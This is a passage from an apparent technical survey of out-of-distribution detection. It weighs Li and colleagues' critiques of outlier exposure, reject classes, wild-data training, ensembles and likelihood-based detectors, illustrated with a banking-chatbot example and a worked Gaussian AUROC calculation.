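Outlier exposure supplies information from outside the ID classes, so the second premise does not apply to it as stated. Li and colleagues respond that features that separate ID data from one set of outliers often fail to separate it from another. In their CIFAR-10 experiment (described under outlier exposure), which used TIN-597 as outliers, detection improved on most semantic shifts but not on MNIST. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on shifted images of ID classes from STL-10, CINIC-10 and a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption.

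Part of that loss may come from the choice of outliers. STL-10, much of CINIC-10 and the TIN-597 outliers all come from ImageNet, so the network may have learned to give low confidence to photographs in ImageNet's style. This shared source cannot explain the loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. A bank that uses outlier exposure should measure both detection and accuracy on banking requests that contain slang.

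Li and colleagues also object that a network trained with outlier exposure still has only ID classes to choose from. This objection is weaker because, according to the 2022 analysis by Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, the ideal prediction under outlier exposure includes an estimate of the probability that an input is ID rather than a training outlier. The network does learn to distinguish ID inputs from the training outliers, but this may not carry over to other outliers. A reject class has the same limit. When Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as ID and with cups and skyscrapers as outliers, the reject class caught bottles and cans but missed hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble the training outliers.

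Methods that train on wild data come closest to addressing the right question, provided that later OOD inputs resemble those in the log. WOODS learns directly from the difference between the wild data and the ID data. SAL first filters the log using the gradients of an ordinary classifier, so it may never select an OOD message that the classifier confidently assigns to an ID class. The argument therefore applies to SAL's filter but not to its second stage, which trains on real OOD inputs.

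Li and colleagues argue that disagreement between an ensemble's models cannot be what identifies OOD inputs. Disagreement reflects uncertainty about which model is right, and that uncertainty would disappear with unlimited ID data, even though OOD inputs would still exist. To test this, they trained only the last layer of a network on three classes and calculated a distribution over its weights. As the training set grew, this distribution narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the result of a single set of weights.

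This does not carry over easily to deep ensembles, which the experiment did not include. Unlimited ID data determine what a network should predict on ID inputs, but a flexible network can still behave in many ways on other inputs. A model with fixed features and a single trainable layer has much less freedom. The five DenseNets in the earlier section were all trained on all of ImageNet and still differed widely in FPR95. The argument is stronger against using disagreement as the score, which already did poorly in Xia and Bouganis's tests, than against averaging several detectors so that some of their errors cancel.

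The same argument applies when clusters are used as pseudo-labels. Training a network to separate clusters of banking messages does not teach it to recognise a restaurant booking as OOD, any more than training it on real request types does. The method's good results depend on pretrained features that already happen to separate the OOD inputs.

Prefix tuning does not need a classifier, but Li and colleagues raise a related objection to language models and other models that estimate how likely an input is. An input's likelihood under the ID data differs from the probability that it is ID, which also depends on its likelihood under the OOD data. In their example, each input is a single number. ID inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and OOD inputs one around 2, both with standard deviation 1. The exact ID likelihood ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%.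 The best possible detector ranks smaller numbers as more ID and reaches 92.1%. An ID model wrongly centred far below 0 would rank inputs almost the same way as the best detector, so a better model of the ID data can be a worse detector.

PTO's likelihood ratio partly addresses this objection, because it divides by the likelihood under a proxy for OOD data. In the same example, the OOD inputs are centred at 2, but dividing by a normal distribution centred at 1 still gives the ideal AUROC of 92.1%. A proxy centred at −2 reverses the ranking and gives 7.9%. A flawed proxy can therefore work as well as the true OOD distribution or much worse than chance, depending on how it is wrong. For the bank, general web text is such a proxy, and only a test on realistic OOD messages can show whether its errors are harmless.
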